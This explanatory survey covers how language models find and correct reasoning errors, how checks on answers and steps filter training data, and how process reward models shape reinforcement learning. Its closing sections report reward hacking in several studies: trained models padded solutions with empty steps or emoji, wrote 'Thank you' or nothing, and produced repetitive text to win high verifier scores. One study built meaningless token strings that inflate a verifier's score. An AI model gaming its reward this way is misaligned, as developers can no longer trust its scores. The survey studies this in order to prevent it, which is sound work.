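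People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the mistake, or correctly identified that there was none, in 52.9% of traces. Asking a model about every step separately and at length produced more false alarms on traces without mistakes, because each extra question was another chance for a false alarm.

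The team then gave the model the true location and had it go back to that step. Accuracy rose on all five tasks, and few right answers became wrong. This is good evidence that finding the error was the bottleneck, but the model also learned from the labels whether there was an error at all, which is a nearly perfect sign of whether the answer was wrong. In most of the tasks, 85% of the traces had wrong answers, so there were few right answers to lose.

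Models have since become better at finding mistakes. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) repeated the test with reasoning models and reports an emerging ability to identify their own errors. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' chains of thought and found that many open models, including some not trained for long reasoning, corrected them while continuing to write. A planted error may be easier to recover from than a natural one, because the model might not have made that mistake itself.

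#### A location or a full diagnosis

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, tested how much a model gains from learning both which step is wrong and what is wrong with it. They sampled 64 solutions to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2026 from Nemotron 3 Super, an open reasoning model. Four other open models examined each of the 1,920 solutions, discussed their findings and produced a list of defects.

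The jury flagged 372 of the 384 wrong answers, but also 505 of the 1,536 right ones. Nemotron then solved every flagged problem again from scratch under two conditions. In one, it received its old trace and a list of the suspect steps by number. In the other, it also received the jury's explanation of each defect and a severity rating.

| Feedback | Flagged wrong answers repaired | Flagged right answers spoiled | Accuracy on all traces |
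|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | – | – | 80.0% |
| Step numbers only | 39.2% | 5.3% | 86.2% |
| Step numbers, explanation and severity | 48.7% | 3.6% | 88.5% |

The base accuracy and the repair rate with step numbers are almost the same as in the invented example at the start of this section, but the false-alarm rate is twice as high, at 33%. Yet accuracy rises by 6.2 points, whereas in the example it fell by 1.2. This is partly because the jury catches 97% of the wrong answers, and partly because the model turns only about one in twenty of the right answers it reconsiders into wrong ones. Even frequent false alarms do little harm if the model usually reaches the same right answer when it solves the problem again.

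The explanations and severity ratings added a further 2.3 points. Both groups got a second attempt at the same problems, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The result also holds when the analysis treats the 30 problems, rather than the 1,920 traces, as the unit. The richer feedback did better on 15 problems and worse on one. But some explanations include the corrected value, so the jury may have revealed part of the solution.

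We don't know how much of the first 6.2 points comes from the step numbers, because the trial had no group that simply tried again and none that was told only that its answer was suspect. Some of the wrong traces had run out of space before reaching an answer, and a plain retry would probably have corrected a few of those. Wang and colleagues also didn't compare the retries with a vote that used as much compute as the retries and the jury combined.

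With the full feedback, retrying only the 338 traces with a defect that the jury called fatal raised accuracy to 85.3%. This kept 62% of the improvement while using 39% of the retries.

### Checking each step while reasoning

A model can also check each step as it writes it, before an error has spread. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, worked out when this helps. In their simplified setting, the model proposes a correct next step with probability $\mu$. It then checks the step, wrongly rejecting a correct one with probability $e_-$ and wrongly accepting an incorrect one with probability $e_+$. After a rejection, it tries again from the same position. The probability that the step it finally accepts is correct is

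$$\frac{\mu(1-e_-)}{\mu(1-e_-)+(1-\mu)e_+}.$$

This is the earlier precision formula applied to a single step. It is at least $\mu$ exactly when $e_- + e_+ \le 1$, meaning the check does no worse than random guessing. This is also the theorem's condition for step checks not to lower accuracy.

For example, let $\mu$ be 0.9, and suppose the check rejects 30% of correct steps and accepts half of the incorrect ones. Each accepted step is then correct with probability 0.926. Even with this poor check, the chance of a right answer over ten steps rises from 35% to 47%, though completing them takes about 15 attempts instead of 10.

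The theorem is consistent with the example in which revision lost 1.2 points, even though that check's error rates, 15% and 40%, were well within the limit. In the theorem, each rejection leads to a fresh attempt that is as good as the model's usual ones, and the model checks that attempt too. If the model in the example could do this with whole answers, its accuracy would rise from 80% to 89%. Instead, it got one revision, which fixed only 40% of the wrong answers and ruined half of the right ones.

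Real models fall in between. If a model has just failed at a step, the step is probably hard for it, so its next attempt is less likely than average to succeed. Yu and colleagues extend the analysis to this case and find that the limit on wrongly rejected steps becomes stricter. The theorem also assumes unlimited compute.

They tested the idea with tiny models of 1, 4 and 16 million parameters, trained from scratch on multiplication and Sudoku. A program labelled the training steps as correct or incorrect. On harder problems of a familiar size, checking and retrying improved accuracy for the two larger models but not for the smallest. The best 4-million-parameter model was as good at Sudoku as OpenAI's o3-mini. Learning to check also improved some models' first attempts, even when the checks were switched off.

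Going back several steps after repeated rejections helped with Sudoku but not with multiplication, as the theory predicts. A Sudoku board with two 7s in the same row is visibly wrong, so the model can tell that it should go back. It can't tell this from a wrong running total in a multiplication, which looks like any other number.

Reinforcement learning on right answers then made the models more accurate at multiplication but not better at checking steps, since they rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more incorrect ones. Yu and colleagues attribute this to limited compute during training, because rejecting a correct step wastes an attempt. These models use no natural language, so the finding may not carry over to large models.

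#### How often reasoning models check for nothing

Large reasoning models have learned to check their work often, and they withdraw many steps. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 classify the steps of four such models on four sets of mathematics problems. Reflections on the model's own reasoning often made up about a third or more of the steps. For Qwen3-8B, 40–58% of these reflections rechecked an earlier result, and most of the others reconsidered the approach. About 85–95% of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result. Reflection was most frequent on MATH, although its problems are easier than those from AIME.

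A recheck can be useful even if it usually confirms the earlier step. If a trace contains ten rechecks and each has a 10% chance of correcting an error, the model corrects one error per trace on average. Removing some rechecks gives better evidence of whether they are wasteful. Long and colleagues stored past rechecks, labeled by whether they had corrected anything. When a model starts a new recheck, their system looks up similar cases and, if those were mostly unnecessary, inserts a short note that steers the model to the next step. This cut token use by up to 20.3% without lowering accuracy.

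## Trials of filtering training data by answers and by steps

Checks can also select a model's training data. In the basic loop, a model writes traces for a large set of problems, a filter keeps the traces that pass some test, and the model trains further on those (fine-tuning). The improved model then writes the next batch. Often, a strong *teacher* model writes the traces and a weaker *student* model trains on them, usually only once.

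The answer filter goes back to *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, about ten worked examples and had it attempt thousands of training problems. They kept the traces with right answers, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on them and repeated the process. This loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems, so they added *rationalization*. For each problem the model got wrong, they gave it the right answer as a hint and had it write a trace leading to that answer. They then added the trace to the training data without the hint.

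On CommonsenseQA, accuracy was 36.6% with prompting, 68.8% with the loop, and 72.5% with the loop and rationalization. Fine-tuning on bare answers gave 60.0%. On GSM8K, which was very hard for GPT-J, the full method raised accuracy only from 3.1% to 10.7%.

The filter keeps any trace that ends in the right answer, including many guesses, because CommonsenseQA has only five options per question. If GPT-J either solved a question or picked an option at random, 36.6% accuracy would mean that it solved about 21% of the questions and guessed another 16% correctly. About 43% of the traces kept in the first round would then be lucky guesses. By the last round, when the model answers 78.2% of the training questions correctly without a hint, the share would be about 7%.

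Zelikman and colleagues also found right answers with empty arguments. The model would write that the answer must have a certain property and that its chosen option has it, without explaining why. Sampling more randomly produced more right answers with bad reasoning. In arithmetic, models trained on those traces began to write meaningless working and stopped improving. The team left open how to filter out bad reasoning on tasks where guessing often works.

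Answer filtering may have another cost. According to *EpiCaR* (2026), it often worsens calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

### What a fair comparison needs

To find out what a step filter adds once the answers are filtered, a team would train four students. The teacher, the problems and the number of training examples would be the same for all four, and only the filter would differ:

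| | No step filter | Step filter |
|---|---|---|
| **No answer filter** | Random traces | Traces with approved steps |
| **Answer filter** | Traces with right answers | Traces with right answers and approved steps |

The most important comparison is within the bottom row. A step filter can beat random choice simply by removing wrong answers, which an answer key does more easily. If that is its only benefit, the step filter will help in the top row but make no difference in the bottom one, where the key has already removed the wrong answers. The top row matters to people who have no key.

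The problems also have to be hard enough for a step filter to make a difference. At the ProcessBench rates, even a perfect step filter would remove almost nothing from answer-filtered grade-school data, but about half of the answer-filtered olympiad data. Finally, the team should check the students' steps as well as their answers, because a step filter might improve the reasoning without raising the score.

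Several studies cover part of this design. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) compares data filtered by checking answers with a random selection of the same size. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares random traces with traces selected using process reward models. The VeriCoT team compared traces that passed its check with random traces, but not with traces selected by answer.

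### Filters favour easy problems and short traces

Training sets with the same number of examples can still differ, because a filter also changes which problems are in them. Suppose a teacher writes 500 5-step traces for easy problems and 500 30-step traces for hard ones, and gets 90% of the easy problems and 30% of the hard ones right. For simplicity, assume that every trace with a right answer is sound, and that the step verifier wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps.

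| Filter | Easy traces | Hard traces | Share of easy traces | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 50% | 17.5 |
| Answers | 450 | 150 | 75% | 11.3 |
| Answers and steps | 407 | 82 | 83% | 9.2 |

The answer filter removes 70% of the hard traces. The step filter then removes 45% of the remaining hard traces, although none of them is flawed, because a long trace gives the verifier more chances to flag a correct step by mistake. A student model trained on the traces that pass both filters could do worse than one trained on random traces, even though every trace that passes is correct.

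The shifts can be larger in practice. Without rationalization, Zelikman and colleagues trained on only the 25% of GSM8K training problems that GPT-J could solve. Rationalization raised the share of training problems used from 69.7% to 86.7% on CommonsenseQA, but it added very few on GSM8K.

Guha and colleagues have evidence that losing hard problems matters. When they selected questions by difficulty or by the length of a model's response, the best method beat random selection by 4% in mathematics and 6% in code. A filter that favours easy problems and short traces selects in the opposite direction. The remedy is to set a quota for each problem or difficulty level, and to sample more traces where few pass the filter.

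### Checking answers from a strong teacher

To test answer filters, Guha and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 traces, applied each filter and kept 31,600. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on eight sets of mathematics, code and science problems. These are the average scores after training on mathematics problems:

| Training traces | All eight tests | Mathematics tests |
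|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 41.9% | 65.6% |
| Random half | 41.6% | 64.8% |
| Shortest answers | 41.1% | 63.7% |
| Verified by a GPT model | 40.0% | 61.4% |

Verification scored 3.4 points lower than random choice on the mathematics tests. The standard errors there are about 1 point, but they cover only repeated testing, not repeated training, so the evidence that verification hurts is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't help. Other filters did best in other subjects. For science, the best one kept the longest answers. The team concluded that no filter was worth the loss of data and left this stage out of their final recipe.

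The verifier in that trial was a model, which can make mistakes. For an earlier version of the dataset, the team checked mathematics against an answer key and code against tests. Training on this verified data instead of unverified data lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's average from 45.0% to 41.9% but raised a 32-billion-parameter student's from 62.1% to 64.5%. It's unclear why the effect would reverse with size, and the two results don't support a general rule for or against verification.

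Filtering code examples with automatically written tests didn't help. GPT-4o-mini wrote a test for each Python solution. A student model trained on 16,000 random examples scored higher on all three coding benchmarks than one trained on 16,000 examples from the filtered set, for example 38.5% to 36.0% on LiveCodeBench. Tests written by a weak model can reject good programs, and easy programs are more likely to pass them.

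The choice of answer checker can matter too. One version of the mathematics filter used a language model to extract and compare answers, and it produced a dataset of 114,000 examples. Another used a program and produced 83,000. The student trained on the larger set scored 44.0% on AIME 2025, and the student trained on the smaller set scored 22.7%. That gap seems too large to come from losing a quarter of the data alone, but it shows that describing a filter only as keeping correct answers is incomplete.

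One plausible reason for these weak results is that a strong teacher model is usually right, so the filter changes only a small part of the data. Another is that traces with wrong answers are more useful for training than they seem.

### Learning from traces with wrong answers

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested the second idea directly in *Shape of Thought*. They had Gemma-2-27B-IT write 64 solutions per problem and sorted these by whether the final answer was right. They then fine-tuned small models on only the solutions with right answers, only those with wrong answers, or only human-written solutions.

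The training sets had about 6,000 to 7,500 examples for MATH, 594 for GSM8K, 354 for MBPP (short Python programs) and 7,131 for Countdown. In Countdown, the model has to combine three or four given numbers into a target using arithmetic. To make 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86, for example, it can write (86 − 50) + 63 − 42. The first column of scores is for the untrained model with four examples in its prompt:

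| Test and student | No fine-tuning | Human-written | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 19% | 23% | 22% |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 25% | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| MBPP, Gemma-2-2B | – | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| MBPP, Llama-3.1-8B | – | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| Countdown, Gemma-2-2B | 6% | – | 16% | 36% |
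| Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | – | 21% | 38% |

The main result in this table is that training on traces with wrong answers beat training on correct human-written ones. But the human-written solutions are a weak baseline, since in three of the four rows with both figures, training on them did no better than a prompt with four examples. The fine-tuning scores are also the highest each student reached at any point in training. Averaged over the training run, Llama scored 15% on MATH when trained on traces with wrong answers and 17% when trained on human-written solutions.

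Chandra and colleagues suspect that the human style is the problem, because it is unlike what the students would write. When Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrased the human solutions, Gemma-2-2B's score on MATH rose from 17% to 20%, and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma's score rose from 30% to 37%. The larger student scored 34% with model-written traces that had right answers.

For filtering, the last two columns matter more. Students trained on right answers did better than those trained on wrong ones in five of the eight rows, by 17 to 20 points on Countdown, and worse in the other three by only 1 or 2 points. So right answers make better training data on at least some tasks. But a real filter makes a smaller change than going from all wrong answers to all right ones. If the teacher is right 80% of the time, filtering raises the share of right answers from 80% to 100%, which is a fifth of that change.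 If the benefit is proportional, Gemma-2-2B would gain 4 points on Countdown and less than 1 on MATH, which fits the weak results with DeepSeek-R1's traces.

#### A comparison of steps with the answers held fixed

In another experiment from the same study, which bears on the steps, the team asked the teacher for deliberately bad solutions to MATH problems. One problem was to find how many lemons are needed for 4 gallons of lemonade if 24 lemons make 32 gallons. The teacher's solution multiplied the ratio of lemons to gallons by the square root of the number of lemons.

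Gemma-2-2B scored 23% when none of its training solutions used invented formulas, 18% when a quarter did, and 8% when all did. It scored 19% when trained on ordinary wrong solutions. The sets behind the 8% and 19% scores both contain only wrong answers from the same teacher, and they were equally predictable to the student at the start of training. An answer filter would treat them identically, yet the scores differ by 11 points, so the quality of the steps matters. A step filter is likely to gain far less than 11 points, however, because the errors it would normally remove are much less serious than invented formulas.

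The team also read a few traces by hand. Four of ten Gemma traces with right answers were fundamentally flawed, and six of ten with wrong answers had only minor problems. In one problem, a student must choose four courses out of six, including English and at least one of algebra and geometry. There are 9 ways to do this. One trace counts the three programs that include both mathematics subjects, counts the same three again twice, and gets 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. Another divides the cases correctly but miscounts the ways of choosing two courses out of three as 6 instead of 3, and gets 3 + 6 + 6 = 15. An answer filter keeps the first trace and discards the second, although the second is arguably the better training example.

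### Damaging long traces

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied the long traces of reasoning models, which include dead ends and corrections. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview that had right answers, either intact or damaged. They also trained it on an equal number of traces with wrong answers.

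| Training traces | Average over four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 54.2% |
| Intact, right answers | 66.3% |
| Wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits randomized | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits randomized | 62.0% |
| All digits randomized | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All thinking deleted, only the final solution left | 49.5% |

(The paper gives 56.7% for the model without fine-tuning, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

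Training on wrong answers lowered the score by 3.2 points, and most of that drop comes from three problems on a 30-problem AIME test. The student model kept about two-thirds of the improvement even when 70% of the digits in its training traces were randomized, but it lost most of the improvement when all the steps were shuffled. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its steps hardly does.

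That is too strong as a general claim. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct already scored 84.8% on MATH problems, so what it mostly needed from the 4,618 examples was not arithmetic but how to work at length, try alternatives and go back, which damaged traces can still show. The Countdown results suggest that damaged traces do more harm when a model has to learn the content. The small models trained from scratch on iGSM also did much worse on longer problems after training on swapped traces.

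Deleting the thinking from a trace leaves a correct, clearly explained solution that a strict step verifier would approve, yet training on such solutions made the student worse than no training at all. The thinking that helped the student includes failed attempts and false claims that the teacher later withdrew. A filter that rejects every trace with a false step would remove many of the best examples of recovering from an error. For long traces, it makes more sense to check whether the steps follow from one another and whether the trace corrects the errors that affect the answer.

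### Filters that check the steps

#### Lean as a judge of training data

*Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation* (Leang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used the theorem prover Lean to filter training data by steps. A language model wrote new questions based on GSM8K and MATH, and two versions of GPT-4o solved each one. GPT-4o then translated the questions and solutions into Lean, which checked each step. If a translation didn't run, GPT-4o was given the error and tried again, up to five times. With these retries, 87% of translations ran, up from 60%, so the filter lost fewer complex problems, which need more attempts.

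If both solutions passed, they became fine-tuning examples. If one passed and one failed, they became a pair for preference training. The final dataset had 3,508 examples. Each row below compares a trained student with the same model prompted to reason step by step:

| Student | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.4% → 83.8% | 44.0% → 46.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.9% → 77.2% | 42.6% → 45.0% |
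| Llama-2-7B | 10.3% → 16.7% | 2.6% → 3.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.4% → 36.5% | 16.2% → 15.0% |

The gains are mostly small, and this comparison can't show whether Lean caused them. Any student might improve after training on 3,508 solutions by GPT-4o, checked or not. Testing this would require one group trained on the same number of unchecked solutions and another trained on solutions with right answers.

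Leang and colleagues also point out that Llama-3.1-8B, when trained on their data, rivals models trained on far larger datasets, such as OpenMath2, which used 14 million examples and scores 84.2% on GSM8K. They take this as evidence for the value of verified steps, but Llama-3.1-8B already scored 82.4% before that training.

#### Process reward models as selectors

Zou and colleagues had a pool of 59,000 long traces by a Gemini model. Four existing PRMs scored the steps, and the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the 1,000 traces with the highest average score from each PRM. For comparison, they also used 1,000 random traces and 1,000 that people had selected:

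| Who chose the 1,000 traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16.7% | 20.0% | 68.4% | 34.8% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 67.8% | 33.3% |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 13.3% | 13.3% | 71.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | 26.7% | 20.0% | 73.2% | 39.4% |
| Qwen PRM, 72B | 33.3% | 26.7% | 77.0% | 39.4% |
| People | 33.3% | 33.3% | 78.8% | 41.4% |

The paper stresses that the PRMs did worse than people and warns that they can pick poor training data. Still, data chosen by the 72B Qwen PRM beat randomly chosen data by 8.6 points on MATH and 4.6 on GPQA. The AIME results are noisy because each AIME has only 30 problems. The Math-Shepherd PRM scored below random choice on every test. It was also very poor at finding wrong steps behind right answers in ProcessBench, while the Qwen PRMs were the best of those tested. This is some evidence that step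 verifiers that are better at finding errors also choose better training data.

This is the strongest result here in favour of a step filter, but it falls in the top row of the four-way comparison. There was no group chosen by right answers, so we can't tell whether the PRM found sounder reasoning or just more right answers. The PRM also kept less than 2% of the pool, so its choices may differ from random ones in subject, difficulty and style.

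The 72B PRM selected training data slightly better when it scored only the final response and ignored the thinking before it, reaching 77.8% on MATH and 40.9% on GPQA. Zou and colleagues think this is because PRMs learned from tidy solutions and misjudge thinking that branches and backtracks. They built their own PRM for this kind of thinking and report an average gain of 12.1% from fine-tuning on the data it selects. Part of its score rewards thinking that resembles the final response. This should penalize digressions, but thinking can also closely resemble a final response that is wrong.

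#### Keeping the steps that several traces share

*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) presented CRAFT, a method that needs neither an answer key nor a trained verifier. CRAFT compares five traces for the same problem, drops steps whose vocabulary is unusual for the group, links the remaining steps into a graph and removes links that too few traces support. A model then writes a new trace from the graph. This applies the idea of majority voting to steps instead of answers.

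CRAFT is meant to catch errors like the one in a trace about the ship TS Leda. The trace infers that the ship has steam turbine engines because *some* quiet ships have them. Its final answer is still right because it depends on a different fact, so an answer filter would keep the trace, and a student model trained on it could learn the bad inference. Other traces for this problem don't mention the engines, so CRAFT would probably drop the step.

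With GPT-5.4-nano, accuracy on OlympiadBench was 44.1% for a single ordinary trace, 57.6% for a vote among ten and 63.2% for CRAFT. On FLD, a set of artificial logic puzzles, the figures were 77.0%, 78.6% and 83.0%. Consensus doesn't explain most of the improvement on OlympiadBench, however. In a separate set of runs, CRAFT scored 60.6% with five traces and 58.1% with only one, when it had no others to compare it with.

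CRAFT also hasn't yet been tested as a source of training data, because Ling, Liu and colleagues didn't fine-tune a student model on its traces. Doing so may not work well for long reasoning. On OlympiadBench, CRAFT's traces average about 7 steps, compared with 40 for ordinary traces, and they leave out the kind of exploration that Li and colleagues found useful. Consensus can also preserve an error that most of the traces share. The Qwen team's consensus filter instead compared two ways of labelling the same solution, and it supplied training data for a PRM.

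### Filtering in practice

When there is a reliable answer key, filtering by answer is the natural starting point, because it takes little compute and solutions with right answers were clearly better training data on Countdown. Adding a step filter is most likely to help where right answers often come from bad reasoning, as on olympiad problems and multiple-choice questions.

Without an answer key, a step filter can help more, because it can also remove traces with wrong answers. The PRM results suggest that a good step filter beats choosing traces at random. Majority voting, which Zelikman and colleagues suggested in 2022, is a simpler substitute. It treats the most common answer among several samples as the key and keeps the traces that agree with it. This has the same limits as using voting to choose an answer.

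#### Setting the threshold

A stricter verifier threshold keeps fewer examples, but a larger share of them have right answers. Suppose a teacher model writes 10,000 traces and 70% of them reach the right answer. At a lenient threshold, the verifier accepts 80% of the traces with right answers and 30% of those with wrong ones, which leaves 6,500 traces, 86% of them right. At a strict threshold, it accepts 40% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones, which leaves 2,950 traces, 95% of them right.

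| Threshold | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5,600 | 900 | 14% |
| Strict | 2,800 | 150 | 5% |

The lenient threshold adds 2,800 right answers and 750 wrong ones. Which threshold is better depends on the student. If it already has the subject knowledge and is being trained to reason at length, wrong answers seem to do little damage, so the extra examples are probably worth including. If it is being trained on a task like Countdown, where a single wrong operation ruins the result, the strict threshold is safer. Extra data can also help very little. Guha and colleagues gained only 0.3 points on average by training on all 63,200 mathematics traces instead of a random half.

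To find the rates for a real verifier, a team needs a few hundred traces with reliable labels, ideally at each level of difficulty. It should set a separate threshold for each level, since a single threshold would mostly remove hard problems. The best way to test the choice is to do a small training run at each of two or three thresholds, plus one on a random sample of the same size. The random-sample run takes little extra work and would have made the Lean trial much easier to interpret.

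#### What to read by hand

The most useful traces to read are accepted ones with right answers on questions that are easy to guess, because they have passed both the answer-key check and the verifier. Rejected traces from hard problems come next. If many of them are sound, the filter is removing the examples that are hardest to replace. Problems that the filter removed entirely are also worth reading. Leang and colleagues lost 30% of a sample of 2,000 questions when translating them into Lean. Some of those were probably unclear, but others may just have been hard to translate.

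Ten traces can reveal a problem, but they are too few to estimate how common it is. If 4 of 10 are flawed, the true share could be from about 12% to 74%. If 40 of 100 are flawed, the range narrows to about 30–50%.

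## Experiments that reward a model for its step scores

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions to each problem, a verifier scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch. If the verifier overrates some kind of text, training makes the model write more of it. After enough rounds, the verifier is scoring solutions unlike the ones its developers tested it on, so its accuracy on ordinary solutions poorly predicts its accuracy on the new ones.

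Suppose a process reward model (PRM) gives high scores to a kind of nonsense that appears in one solution in 10,000. Someone who uses the PRM to pick the best of eight solutions will encounter it about once in 1,250 problems. A training run with 500 updates, each using eight solutions to each of 64 problems, samples 256,000 solutions. About 26 of them would contain the nonsense even if it never became more common, and each high reward makes it more common. Researchers usually call the result *reward hacking*, which is another name for gaming the verifier.

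### When every extra step pays

The standard method adds up the rewards for all the steps in a solution. Five steps that each score 0.9 give a total of 4.5. If the model splits each step in two and each half also scores 0.9, the total doubles to 9, although the argument is the same and the lowest step score is still 0.9.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) reported an early example of this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a reward for right answers, and in some runs they added a score for each step from a process reward model (PRM). With the PRM, solutions grew longer and contained many more steps, but these were mostly empty.

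In one example, the model has to find the tenth term of a sequence. Its first step is "Understand pattern", which scores 0.98. "Find known numbers" scores 0.97 and "Solve" scores 0.93, although the model hasn't solved anything. A later step is a single emoji and scores 0.20. The whole solution receives about 146 points. In the team's setup, a correct answer was worth 5 points, so 25 emoji steps would score as much as a correct answer.

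The PRM was trained on sampled continuations, so it scores a step by how likely the solution is to succeed from there. A solution that begins with "Understand pattern" can still succeed, so the scores for the opening steps aren't mistakes by that measure. The problem comes from adding up the scores, which rewards the model repeatedly for being in a good position.

#### Capping the total

Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. One, *Clip*, subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero, so extra steps can never raise the total. With a threshold of 0.8, a score of 0.9 becomes 0 and a score of 0.5 becomes −0.3.

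*Delta* rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. Suppose the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The first two earn 0.1 and 0.2, the third earns its full 0.6, and the last step earns only the reward for the answer. The intermediate scores cancel (the sum *telescopes*), so the step rewards add up to 0.9, the first step's score. From any step onwards, the step rewards add up to that step's score, so nothing the model writes later can increase that total.

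The progress reward that Setlur and colleagues recommend also telescopes, but in the other direction, because it is the chance of success after a step minus the chance before it. A step that leaves the chance at 0.9 gets zero reward, however often the model repeats it.

| Reward | Right answers on MATH |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.9% |
| Answers only | 30.6% |
| Answers and an outcome reward model | 30.6% |
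| Answers and summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Answers and step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Answers and step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Answers and step scores with both | 31.4% |

The 11.2% is from the first of five passes through the data, because performance got worse after that. The remedies prevent the collapse, but they add less than a percentage point to what the answer reward achieves alone. On the strongest model tested, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, reinforcement learning with both remedies raised accuracy from 83.30% to 83.38%. Delta limits only the total reward, so if the PRM overrates a step, training still makes that step more likely.

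A fixed penalty per step and an adjustment for length were more obvious fixes, but less reliable. When Gao and colleagues added repeated text to correct solutions, the padded versions could still get higher rewards than the originals under either fix.

### Paying for the weakest step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that training should score a solution by its weakest step, as best-of-N selection often does. In its method, PURE, every step up to and including the weakest one receives the weakest step's score, and later steps receive nothing.

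One of their examples shows why summing step scores fails even when the PRM scores the steps correctly. A solution opens with three planning steps, which score well, and then contains errors, which the PRM correctly scores low. Summing the scores makes the planning steps more likely and the attempts to solve the problem less likely, so the model learns to plan and then stop. Using the minimum score instead makes all nine steps less likely, and the first wrong step's probability falls the most.

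The team trained a PRM on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues and used it on about 8,000 MATH problems. With summed rewards, training collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the average over five mathematics tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. The minimum was stable for over 200 updates. The table gives the average on the same five tests:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
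|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Answers only | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Step scores only (minimum) | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| Step scores, plus answers for a tenth of the problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

Training with a PRM alone can match training with an answer key, which is useful where there is no key. It also reached the same accuracy on MATH in about 30% of the updates. Adding a few known answers helped all three models, but for the model that scored 53.3%, nearly all of the lead over training with answers alone comes from AMC23, a 40-problem test where it got 33 right instead of 24. On the other four tests, the lead is under a point.

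These scores also come from the best checkpoint in each run, so they don't reflect any later decline. At update 270, the share of right answers dropped sharply while the PRM's rewards kept rising. The same thing eventually happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

By then the model had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A PRM reads from left to right, so its score for a polite opening can't reflect the fact that no solution follows. Using the minimum step score as the reward encourages such responses, and the omission of risky steps in general, because removing a step can never lower the minimum. If three steps score 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7, deleting the third raises the solution's score from 0.7 to 0.9. Summing the step scores instead encourages the model to add unnecessary steps.

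The known answers prevented this, since "Thank you" doesn't match any answer key. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, training ran normally for about 360 updates, and then the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct. Training collapsed within five updates of the first such solutions. The team tried giving no reward to repetitive text, but the model produced forms of repetition that their measure didn't detect.

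### High scores with almost no right answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) measured how easily a model can game a process reward model (PRM). They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME problems using only the PRM's score as the reward. The score rose above 0.9 out of 1, but fewer than 4% of the answers were right. They attribute about 43% of the increase in score to style.

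The experiments used two PRMs, and the model exploited them in opposite ways. When the reward was a Skywork PRM's score for the last step, the model wrote elaborate but flawed arguments. When the reward was the lowest step score from the 7B PRM by Zhang and colleagues, it avoided errors by writing as little as possible, which Cheng and colleagues also saw when they used the minimum. This happened even though the 7B PRM had done well on ProcessBench, which tests for finding errors in ordinary solutions.

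Accuracy was bound to be low in this experiment, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model fails nearly every AIME problem anyway. The result shows that a model can get a near-perfect step score with almost no right answers, but not how much accuracy a stronger model would lose.

Simpler tests gave some warning, but it was unreliable. Rephrasing a solution or making it wordier shouldn't change its score much, and in most cases it changed both PRMs' scores by less than 0.1. Attaching a solution to an unrelated question typically lowered the Skywork PRM's score by about 0.8 but barely changed the Qwen PRM's score. The Qwen PRM reacted more strongly to false assumptions planted in the steps, though it missed many.

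The team also searched for meaningless strings that raise the score of a flawed solution. A string of 100 tokens, mostly words like "therefore" and formatting marks, raised a small Skywork PRM's score from 0.24 to 0.95. The same kind of attack lowered the Qwen PRM's score from 0.66 to 0.44. On this test alone, the Qwen PRM would have seemed robust, but reinforcement learning still exploited it.

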